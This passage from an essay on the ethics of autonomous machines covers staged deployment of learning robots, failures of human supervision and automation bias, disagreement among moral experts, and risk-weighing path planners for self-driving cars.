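A handover can also fail. The proposed vehicle would estimate the last moment when a person's answer could still be useful, explain the conflict to them, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer came. Rakow and colleagues report no test of the design, so it is unknown how often people would answer in time or understand the explanation. A car with two seconds to act will usually carry out the fallback.

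### Planning for misalignment

*Acceptable Misalignment (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026)*, a paper from October 2026, argues that developers should prepare for some failures instead of trying to align a robot perfectly. It is about robots that go on learning in use, including ones that set some of their own goals. It identifies four obstacles to full alignment:

- Authority: somebody must choose the values, and nobody can consult everyone.
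- Selection: a short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, and a long list is likely to contain conflicts.
- Change: people's values change over time.
- Technical realisation: engineers may be unable to encode or teach values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

These obstacles make it very unlikely that any robot will satisfy everyone in every situation, but they matter less for some norms. Nobody disputes that a robot should not drop the person it is lifting, so the remaining difficulty there is technical.

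Van Lier and colleagues argue that misalignment is acceptable only if the residual risk is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare a robot to a playground, where children will sometimes fall however carefully the designers work. To judge whether a risk is limited, people should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is reversible. They might therefore tolerate a frequent failure that is easy to repair but reject the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, even an improbable one.

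A small risk can still be unjustified if it falls entirely on people who had no say in it. For instance, Waymo's low rate of injuries to cyclists is evidence that the risk is limited, but it doesn't show whether cyclists could refuse it or can get redress. A judgement that a risk is justified must also be open to change, as playground owners found when hotter summers made some equipment burn children.

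Van Lier and colleagues designed this test for robots that help people and do not apply it to weapons. Autonomous weapons would have great difficulty passing its second part, because civilians near a target cannot refuse the risk and few could expect compensation from the army that attacked them.

They propose introducing robots in four stages:

1. Developers test the robot and remove features that give a false impression of its abilities, such as eyes that cannot see.
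2. Experts on the intended setting, including practitioners, regulators and ethicists, list the ways the robot could fail there. They accept the remaining risk, reject the robot, or require changes to it or its surroundings.
3. An organisation such as a hospital or museum introduces the robot gradually. The people involved eliminate unwanted behaviour and agree on what the robot may learn to do.
4. Private owners can use the robot within those limits. Authorities could require licences for some robots and remove dangerous ones from homes, as they do with animals.

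Van Lier and colleagues suspect that a human voice is one of the features that mislead people, so the childish voice of the Seoul robot doll would need to be examined at the first stage. The second stage relies on expert-derived norms as much as GenEth does. The experts decide which of the robot's failures other people should have to accept, though they don't tell the robot how to weigh harm against autonomy.

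The paper argues for this procedure but reports no trial of it. It sets no numerical threshold for a limited risk and does not specify who would oversee the stages. Starting in organisations is sensible because staff can watch the robot and switch it off. But hospital patients are often frailer than people at home, so early mistakes could affect those least able to cope with them.

### Whether human supervision works

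Handovers and staged trials depend on people noticing that something is wrong and acting in time. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the driver, rather than emergency braking, once a crash was imminent.

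The driver was looking at her phone. The Board concluded in 2019 that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, inadequate supervision of its drivers and a failure to counter their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

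In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if she had little real control. The Tempe driver bore some blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost always works and taking over within seconds when it doesn't, which people do badly.

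Paying attention may not be enough for a human supervisor to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then approached a rubbish bag or a stationary vehicle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, although the researchers had explained the car's limitations. They had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it.

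People also defer to machines that only give advice, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors, all previously trained in AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of them. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice.

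Professional experience offers only partial protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

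Neither medical study involved a robot or a weapon, and planted errors may be more common than errors in practice. But rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because people would have less reason to expect them. These results count against supervision as a general remedy, and against assuming that a remote assistant will always give a vehicle the right answer.

Supervision also conflicts with the reasons for using autonomous systems. Matthias notes that if a human expert were available to check every diagnosis a machine made, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expects a similar problem in war, where waiting for human approval could become a disadvantage as fighting speeds up. Someone who approved every attack the software recommended would still satisfy a rule requiring human approval.

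Leaving moral decisions to people is more promising in elder care, because a nurse who learns that a patient has refused a pill has time to talk to the patient and find out things the robot did not report. A person in a moving car seldom has time to decide or a way to learn more, so someone has to choose the car's fallback manoeuvre before it leaves the depot.

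## Whether experts agree, and what authority their agreement has

Most proposals for governing these machines rely on experts at some point. Ethicists supply the verdicts for GenEth, driving examiners help define careful driving, and specialists would decide which of a care robot's failures a hospital should accept. A manufacturer or regulator can build on the experts' judgement if they agree, but if they don't, whoever picks the experts has a large influence on how the machine behaves.

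### What each kind of expert can supply

People use "moral expert" for several different abilities. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguish between knowing a lot about moral philosophy, living a good life, and being able to help other people make better moral decisions. Hospitals employ ethicists to help others decide, which takes knowledge of medicine as well as ethics. A professor can teach the ethics of refusing treatment for years without meeting a patient whose capacity to refuse is in doubt.

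People with no training can also know things that experts need. A patient usually knows better than her doctor what matters to her, and a cyclist knows how it feels when a car goes by at arm's length. A norm for how cars should pass cyclists draws on all these kinds of knowledge.

| Part of the norm | Example | Who can best supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter | Injury, fear, delay | Ethicists and cyclists |
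| What the law already settles | When overtaking is illegal | Lawyers |
| What good practice looks like | Hanging back before a bend | Driving examiners |
| How each action changes the danger | The extra risk from passing 20 centimetres closer | Engineers |
| How much danger a given delay justifies | Risk to the cyclist against seconds saved | No profession alone |

The last part is the hardest. An engineer can estimate the risk to the cyclist, and an ethicist can explain why it matters that the cyclist never agreed to it, but neither kind of expertise can determine how many seconds would justify the risk.

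### Forty-six experts on two crashes

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) describe their interviews as the first research into the ethical opinions of the people who design, deploy and regulate autonomous vehicles. The Basel team interviewed 46 of them. Of these, 33 had worked directly on developing the vehicles, ten had broader experience in AI, automation or traffic control, and three were regulators. The interviewees took part as technical and regulatory experts, not as ethicists.

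Each participant considered two crashes in which somebody had to die. In one, a car rounds a blind bend, finds two pedestrians in the road and can avoid only one of them. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car. The car can hit it and kill the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed the facts, for example by adding people, making someone a child, or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the participant would change their mind.

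Eight participants changed their opinions on both crashes and 13 kept both. Six changed only on the pedestrians, two changed only on the boulder, and 11 wavered without settling on a new answer. The remaining six gave no usable answer. One said there was no correct choice and suggested tossing a coin. Another reasonably objected that a real car has more than two options.

Seventeen participants appealed to the number of lives saved, ten to obeying the rules of the road, and ten to who was responsible or had accepted the risk. Five mentioned the victims' character or value to society, and three insisted on protecting the car's occupant. Some gave more than one kind of reason. These counts are a poor measure of disagreement because they only cover what people brought up in conversation, and someone who never mentioned the number of lives saved may still think it matters.

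The direct conflicts are better evidence. One participant would program the car to hit whichever pedestrian was there illegally, while another considered the idea of jaywalking itself unethical because it takes public space away from people. Eight firmly believed that the car's occupant should bear the danger from the boulder, reasoning that the occupant had chosen to travel. One of the eight applied this even to children, because their parents had accepted the danger for them. Three other participants were just as firm that the occupant should come first.

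Milford and colleagues conclude that there was "very little observable homogeneity" among the experts. Their sample can't show how common each opinion is, because they recruited people deliberately and through referrals, mostly from Western countries. The few participants from other backgrounds had worked in the West for a long time. Interviewers also adapted their challenges to each answer, so a participant who kept both opinions may have faced easier challenges. Nearly everyone considered the pedestrians before the boulder, which could have influenced their answer about the boulder.

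### What philosophers agree on

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a much larger survey, in which 1,785 philosophers answered between 50 and 100 questions each in 2020. On moral theory, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% towards deontology (which starts from duties) and 31% towards consequentialism (which judges actions by their results). Respondents could choose more than one theory.

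They agreed more on some cases than on any theory. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Sixty-three per cent thought one ought to switch it, 13% thought one ought not to, and the rest gave another answer. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Fifty-six per cent were against pushing him and 22% were in favour. Agreement was higher on some practical questions. Seventy-five per cent considered capital punishment impermissible, and 82% considered abortion permissible in the first three months if there were no special circumstances.

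These figures give the Andersons some support, since philosophers who hold different theories often reach the same verdict. The survey probably also understates agreement on ordinary cases. It included trolley problems, which philosophers discuss because they find them hard, but not easier questions such as whether a car should brake for a child.

About a third of those who answered a question on moral principles leaned towards particularism, the view that right and wrong in particular cases don't depend on general principles. This result is less helpful to the Andersons, because a particularist could agree with every verdict entered into GenEth and still reject the principle it infers from them.

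The survey covered philosophers in general and had a response rate of 23%. Only 358 respondents listed normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong, as a specialism. Four-fifths of respondents worked in the analytic tradition and more than half at American institutions, so the survey is no better than the Basel interviews at showing what experts elsewhere think.

### Order and wording

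An ethicist's verdict is a weak basis for a norm if it depends on which case she read first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have twice tested whether the order of cases affects philosophers' verdicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

Their second experiment gave philosophers a good chance to do better. A draft of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* reports that 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees took part. Each rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One involved flipping a switch, and the other involved either pushing someone into the path of a runaway boxcar or dropping him there through a trapdoor.

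Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same if they saw the switch case first, and 56% did if they saw it second. The change among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that specialising in ethics reduces the effect of order.

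Wording also affected the philosophers' choices. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described by how many would be saved. (These figures also include a similar scenario about a nuclear accident.) Half of the participants were told to reflect and consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce either effect. Being familiar with the problems or already having a stable opinion about them did not reduce the effects either. The published version, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), reaches the same general conclusion.

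The results of the second scenario that each person read count against one possible defence of the philosophers, that they were responding sensibly to the words. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it looks. But then the wording should have mattered just as much in the second scenario, and it hardly did. Across all participants, 60% chose the gamble with one wording and 56% with the other.

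Order effects are a problem for GenEth. If several ethicists worked through its cases in the same order, they might agree partly because of the order. The danger is greatest for close decisions. The order is unlikely to change anyone's answer in a clear case, such as whether a car should leave its lane to avoid running over a child.

A fixed method of reasoning may help experts resist bias. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and colleagues found that wording had very little effect on judges who were applying proportionality analysis, a structured test that courts use in constitutional cases. They attribute this to legal training and experience. But the same judges were still susceptible to other biases in decisions that did not involve the test, which suggests that the test itself may be part of the reason.

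### Whether to defer to moral experts

The philosopher Peter Singer defended the idea of moral expertise in his article *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to gather the facts and think about them, so they should reach sound answers more often than people without these advantages.

Several philosophers have denied that moral philosophers have moral expertise. As Watson and Guidry-Grimes recount, C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. David Archard argues that they build their theories on common-sense morality, which everyone already knows, so they can't claim to know something other people don't.

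Archard's argument seems too quick. Everyone may know that a driver should keep in lane and avoid hitting people, but it takes some analysis to notice that a principle built from six sensible verdicts ranks each of those duties above the other. Singer's experts should be good at finding such contradictions, but that skill doesn't guarantee that they know how to resolve them. The experiments on order and wording also count against any claim that philosophers' immediate reactions to cases are especially reliable. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that anyone defending those reactions has to show that they differ from other people's and are better.

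Even if some people know more about ethics, it may be wrong to defer to them. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that anyone who accepts another person's moral command as final gives up the responsibility to think for themselves. It is also hard to tell whom to trust, because ethicists have no record comparable to a weather forecaster's, which anyone can check against the weather.

Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe two views of how far laypeople should defer to experts. Linda Zagzebski argues that an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons, because people who defer to experts form more true beliefs. Jennifer Lackey replies that this leaves the layperson unable to reject an expert who says something outrageous, such as a respected pastor who declares women morally inferior. She prefers to treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses whose testimony a jury weighs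 with the other evidence.

Lackey's view suits autonomous machines better than Zagzebski's, whose argument depends on knowing that the experts are usually right, which is in doubt in ethics. But a passenger can't weigh an ethicist's advice while the car is swerving, so someone has to weigh it earlier. A panel could publish its verdicts and reasons, and a regulator or legislature could accept, change or reject them before the machine goes into service. The panel's agreement would then be evidence for a norm, but only the regulator or legislature, which the public can hold to account, would have the authority to impose it.

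Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they start from different theories. If a consequentialist and a deontologist reach the same verdict, a flaw in one theory can't explain why they agree, although a shared culture or the same badly worded question might. But experts who agree for different reasons may disagree about new cases. In the Basel interviews, some participants kept the car off the pavement because pavements are for pedestrians, and others because the occupant had accepted the risk. If the occupant were an unconscious patient on the way to hospital, the rule about pavements would still apply, but it would be harder to say that the patient had accepted the risk.

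### What the Andersons' rule would exclude

The Andersons would keep machines from making decisions wherever ethicists disagree. How much this excludes depends on how much agreement counts as consensus. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, the most common answer on abortion would meet an 80% threshold, but those on capital punishment and the trolley problem would not. All three would meet a 60% threshold, but the most common answer on the footbridge case would not. If consensus required unanimity, none of the four would qualify.

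Suppose a panel is deciding how closely a car may pass a cyclist to save its passenger ten seconds. Every member accepts a gap of 1.5 metres and rejects 30 centimetres, but they disagree about everything in between. The rule would then make the car wait until it had 1.5 metres. This delays the passenger, but the car can still do its job. In the boulder case, however, the car can't wait. If the rule barred cars from making that choice because experts disagree about it, no autonomous car could use a road with a pavement. The rule therefore has to be limited to choices that come up regularly.

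A care robot might have to decide whether to remind an elderly woman again after she refuses a pill, when it isn't clear that she understands the danger. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a similar case in a hospital. A 60-year-old patient whose capacity is unclear asks to stop the dialysis that could keep her alive for years. Her doctor regards this as a request for suicide and continues the dialysis, and a nurse anonymously calls in an ethicist. The five ethicists who tested GenEth also disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal, so the rule would probably forbid the second reminder. It would still allow the first one, and the robot could tell a nurse. Losing the second reminder would matter little during the day but more at night, when there may be no nurse to tell.

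The rule would exclude most cases in war. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how people apply proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens judged how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in two military scenarios. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on the scenarios.

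Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, found that 331 legal experts' judgements about targeted killings also responded to facts that ought to matter. Experts therefore seem able to recognise what makes an attack more or less justified, even though they disagree about when the harm becomes excessive. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 study, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

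Under the Andersons' rule, a weapon could not decide to launch any attack likely to kill civilians, but it could still intercept a missile over the open sea. Leaving the other attacks to an officer would not produce an agreed answer, since officers disagree too, but someone could then be held accountable for the decision. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests concentrating instead on what an army does before deciding to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards.

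### Choosing a panel and recording dissent

A panel needs people for every row of the table on passing cyclists, including the people at risk. Its ethicists should hold different theories and come from different regions. Neither the manufacturer nor an army whose weapons they will judge should choose them. In the study of proportionality, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, so an organiser could influence the result by choosing which officers to invite. Drawing members at random from a list of qualified people would make this harder.

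The panel also has to be big enough for its agreement to be good evidence that ethicists in general agree. If a proportion p of all qualified ethicists would accept a verdict, the chance that n of them chosen at random all accept it is pⁿ. If 70% would accept it, five ethicists would all accept it about 17% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for a consensus. Twenty would all accept it less than 0.1% of the time.

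Members should write down their verdicts before they discuss them, so that a confident colleague doesn't decide the outcome. The organisers should give each member the cases in a different order and vary the wording. The members can then discuss their differences and vote again. The organisers should record both votes, because a verdict that rose from 11 supporters to 19 after discussion deserves more scrutiny than one that began with 19.

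Engineers can use dissent only if the record includes the reasons for it. The ICRC's report on an expert meeting about proportionality separates the experts' comments from the background information, so readers can tell what was said in the discussion. A panel on machines could also record the vote, the reasons on each side, and what change in the facts would alter each member's verdict. For example, 17 of 20 members might accept a car leaving a gap of 1.2 metres, two might reject it because it would frighten children on bicycles, and one might refuse to answer without knowing the speed. An engineer could respond to those three members by slowing the car and leaving more room near schools.

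### A study that would measure agreement

None of the existing research shows how much experts agree about the ordinary decisions these machines make. A study could measure this by randomly sampling ethicists, practitioners, lawyers, engineers and people at risk in each domain, from several parts of the world. With 100 people in each group, it could measure 90% agreement to within about six percentage points. The researchers would decide in advance what level of agreement counted as consensus.

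Participants would judge several dozen cases, most of them routine, in random order. They could reject the question or ask for more facts. A few weeks later they would judge some of the cases again, reworded, to show how stable their verdicts were. The researchers would also change one fact at a time in the cases that produced agreement, to see whether participants still agreed.

The cases for drivers would state the risk of injury at each passing distance. The cases for elder care would vary the danger of a missed dose and how well the patient understood it, and older people would judge them alongside nurses and geriatricians. The study of weapons would be the hardest to run. It would need officers from several armies and civilians who have lived under bombardment, and they would have to give the largest number of deaths they would accept as well as answer yes or no.

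If experts' verdicts on routine cases were consistent across groups, regions and wordings of the question, GenEth would have a sound basis for much of a machine's ordinary work. But the results on proportionality suggest that experts would agree on what makes an action worse and disagree on when it becomes unacceptable. In that case, expert panels could rank a machine's options, but legislatures would have to set the limits.

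## Driving: sharing risk and obeying the rules of the road

Most arguments about the ethics of self-driving cars concern crashes in which the car must choose whom to hit. The Moral Machine surveyed millions of people about such crashes, and the Basel researchers asked people who build and regulate the cars about two of them. Cars already in service routinely make a less dramatic moral choice when they pass a cyclist or pull out of a junction, because each time they divide a small risk between their passengers and everyone else. Experts who write norms for driving have to decide which kind of choice to focus on.

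### Forced crashes and everyday risk

One reason to study forced crashes is that large fleets drive enough miles for rare events to recur. Waymo's cars cover about 50 million miles a quarter, so a choice that came up once in 100 million miles would come up about twice a year. Most people make allowances for a human driver who reacts by instinct, but a manufacturer decides months earlier and owes people an explanation. Forced crashes also help distinguish between principles that are hard to tell apart in ordinary driving. For example, a car's normal behaviour doesn't show whether its makers think a passenger accepted the danger by getting in.

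De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), consider these cases too contrived to guide engineers or policymakers. The car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to determine whom it hits, and its sensors must establish all this in a fraction of a second. In most real emergencies, a car that can still steer precisely can also brake. In a later paper with Andrea Censi of the rulebooks project, De Freitas and colleagues proposed testing cars for common sense in more realistic situations, as part of a driving test for machines.

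In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the American transport researcher Noah Goodall keeps the moral question but asks engineers to think about uncertain harm instead of trolley problems. A car driving between a lorry and a small hatchback, for instance, can move a few centimetres towards either. Moving away from the lorry protects the car's passenger but leaves less room for the hatchback. There will probably be no crash, but the car has still shifted some risk from its passenger to the people in the hatchback.

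Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who ran the social dilemma surveys, later connected the two kinds of choice by comparing software to bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some vehicles that protect the vehicle but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. Drivers who fit bull bars don't choose to kill anybody, but across a whole country the bars shift deaths from one group to another. Software settings can do the same, even though the people who choose them don't choose who dies. If a fleet passes cyclists two billion times a year, and a setting that makes the cars pass closer adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the cyclist each time, about two more cyclists will die every year.

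Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) build on this idea in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, noting that the European Commission's expert group also regards dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. Li and Okhrin (2025) warn in *Learning to Drive Ethically* that attention to extreme cases can obscure the everyday decisions that together shape public safety, such as how closely to follow another vehicle and when to give way to pedestrians.

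Everyday risk deserves more of an expert panel's time than forced crashes, because it covers nearly everything the cars do. Forced crashes are still useful for testing whatever formula engineers adopt for ordinary driving. A formula that seems fair for passing cyclists is flawed if it would also have a car kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a broken arm.

### How a planner weighs risk

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, written at the Technical University of Munich, repeats the same four steps at every moment of a journey:

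1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. To reach the top level, a path must stay below a maximum acceptable risk, among other conditions.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner works out the chance of hitting them. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, which the researchers based on the likelihood of serious injury in American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A colliding with road user B, that change is

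Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kilograms and a car weighs 1,500, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the combined change in speed and the car about 6%. The model also treats people outside vehicles separately from those inside them. It ignores damage to property, and it leaves out age, gender and quality of life.

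The planner then combines four principles for distributing the risk:

- Total risk: keep the average risk across all road users low.
- Equality: keep the differences between people's risks small.
- The worst-off: keep the most severe possible injury as mild as possible, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility: give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for creating it.

Each principle except responsibility has its own weight. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't recommend values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk, which they think should come from a social consensus among all road users.

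### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road. Path A passes close to the cyclist. Path B swings wide, which halves the chance of hitting the cyclist but brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The figures below are invented. Probabilities are per million passes, and risk is the expected harm per million passes, measured on the same scale for everyone.

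| | Path A: pass close | Path B: swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Passenger's risk | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Difference between them | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Risk of whoever is worst off | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A planner that minimised only the total risk would choose path A, while one that equalised the risks or protected whoever faced the greatest risk would choose path B.

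Both choices are defensible. Path A does the least harm overall, and the passenger could fairly ask why he should accept 1.3 units of extra risk to spare the cyclist 1.0. But on path A the cyclist bears ten times the passenger's risk and gets nothing in return, since only the passenger arrives sooner.

Geisslinger and colleagues' own rule for the worst-off would rate these paths equally, because it compares only the most severe possible injury, which is 0.5 on both, and leaves out the probability. The rule could make a car slow down, because slower collisions do less harm, but it would not make the car move over to reduce the chance of a collision. Leaving out probability also makes this term far larger than the others. The researchers shrink it by raising the harm to a power, whose value they do not specify. In this example, the power would have to be about 20 to reduce a harm of 0.5 to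 one in a million, the size of the risks it is compared with.

With equal weights on the average risk and the difference, path A scores 1.1 + 1.8 = 2.9 and path B scores 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. The car takes the path with the lower score, so it swings wide. It would pass close only if the average had nearly nine times the weight of the difference. But the table omits the driver coming the other way, and leaving one person out of the calculation can matter as much as choosing the wrong weights. If that driver's risk is also 1.5 on path B and zero on path A, the total risk on path B rises to 4.0, and the car passes close once the average has about 1.7 times the weight of the difference.

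Equality can also favour making everyone worse off, a weakness that philosophers call levelling down. Imagine a path C on which the cyclist and the passenger each face a risk of 2.5. With equal weights, its cost is 2.5 + 0 = 2.5, which is lower than path A's 2.9. If a lorry blocked path B, the planner would therefore choose path C over path A, although both people are safer on path A. Minimising the greatest individual risk would favour path A instead, so it seems a better way to protect the cyclist.

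A ceiling on individual risk offers more direct protection. If the maximum acceptable risk were 1.8, the planner would reject path A whatever the weights, as long as it had a valid alternative. One alternative is to stay behind the cyclist, as the car does in an example from Geisslinger and colleagues.

Waiting delays the passenger. For valid paths, the planner adds penalties for slow progress and discomfort to the penalty for risk, so whoever sets the weights also decides how much risk is acceptable to save a second. If waiting is practically safe and takes ten seconds longer, a planner that chooses path B accepts 2.5 units of total risk to save those ten seconds, or 0.25 units per second. That exchange rate then determines the passing distance, even if nobody has written the rate down.

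### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The responsibility principle gives each road user a score from 0 to just under 1. The score is higher for people who break traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle, or have more room to avoid the collision, as the rear driver does in a rear-end crash. The planner multiplies each person's risk by their score and subtracts the result from the total. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians who know automated cars will stop from running in front of them.

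They say that the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk without a benefit to someone. Their published formula doesn't guarantee this, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but not the responsibility discount. With two road users and a responsibility score of 0.6, each extra unit of risk to the responsible person adds 0.5 to the planner's cost and subtracts 0.6, so under these two terms alone, endangering that person would lower the cost. Dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would solve the problem.

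The moral difficulty is harder to fix. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that one pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness and another because someone is chasing her. The car's sensors would detect much the same thing in both cases, so its software would reduce the weight it gives to each pedestrian's safety by the same amount. Traffic law also assigns fault after the event, when a court can hear an explanation, whereas a car that gives less weight to a jaywalker's safety penalizes the jaywalker before any explanation can be heard.

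### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving equal weight to the principles they tested. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the ethical one. They still faced higher risks than other people because a collision would injure them more.

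The same risk model chose the paths and scored them, so these results show that the planner follows its formula. The crashes in the simulation are a more independent test, and the advantage was smaller there. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation.

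Li and Okhrin use a similar definition of risk but train a driving program by trial and error. The program learns to drive as well as possible while keeping its accumulated ethical risk below a fixed limit, and it replays rare, dangerous moments more often so that it learns from them. Li and Okhrin report that it reduced ethical risk compared with other methods and still drove well. But they gave the program the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random error added. A car on the street has to predict those paths, and pedestrians and cyclists are the hardest road users to predict.

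Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. They point out that a collision can hurt one party more than the other, and that one party may have less information about what the other is going to do. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have information showing that the manoeuvre is safe, which the other driver lacks. The criticism about knowledge is fair, but the one about injury seems mistaken, since Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model does distinguish between a cyclist and someone in a car.

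Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do next. They tested three versions in 683 scenarios: a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk, an altruistic version that considered only other people's, and a collective version that averaged the two. Compared with the selfish version, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

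The collective planner also changed how the car merged into traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and took a wider gap further back when they couldn't. A version for cyclists might leave more room when passing someone who hasn't seen the car coming. That would address only part of the fear a close pass causes, because a cyclist who can see exactly where a car is going may still be frightened by it. The researchers also set the other drivers' level of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect are still at an early stage.

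### What expert bodies have written

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the transport ministry, published 20 rules in 2017. Its most important rule for ordinary driving is that a government should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers. Cars should avoid getting into critical situations. If a crash is unavoidable, they must damage property or injure animals rather than injure people. The Commission banned distinguishing between people by age or other personal features. It also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, although it thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighing personal features binding.

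The European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations in 2020, covering safety, data, transparency and responsibility. It went further than the German panel on how to share risk. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group called for pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users, and for manufacturers to manage risk using shared ethical principles. ISO 39003, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, sets out ethical matters for designers to consider but does not prescribe what a car should do.

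The German and European documents are hard to reconcile on unavoidable crashes. The German Commission held that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The European approach treats such a dilemma as an extreme case of managing risk, so the car would use the same formula for it as for passing a cyclist. The European approach is more candid, because a moving car can't avoid choosing, but the German objection is a good reason to be modest about the answer.

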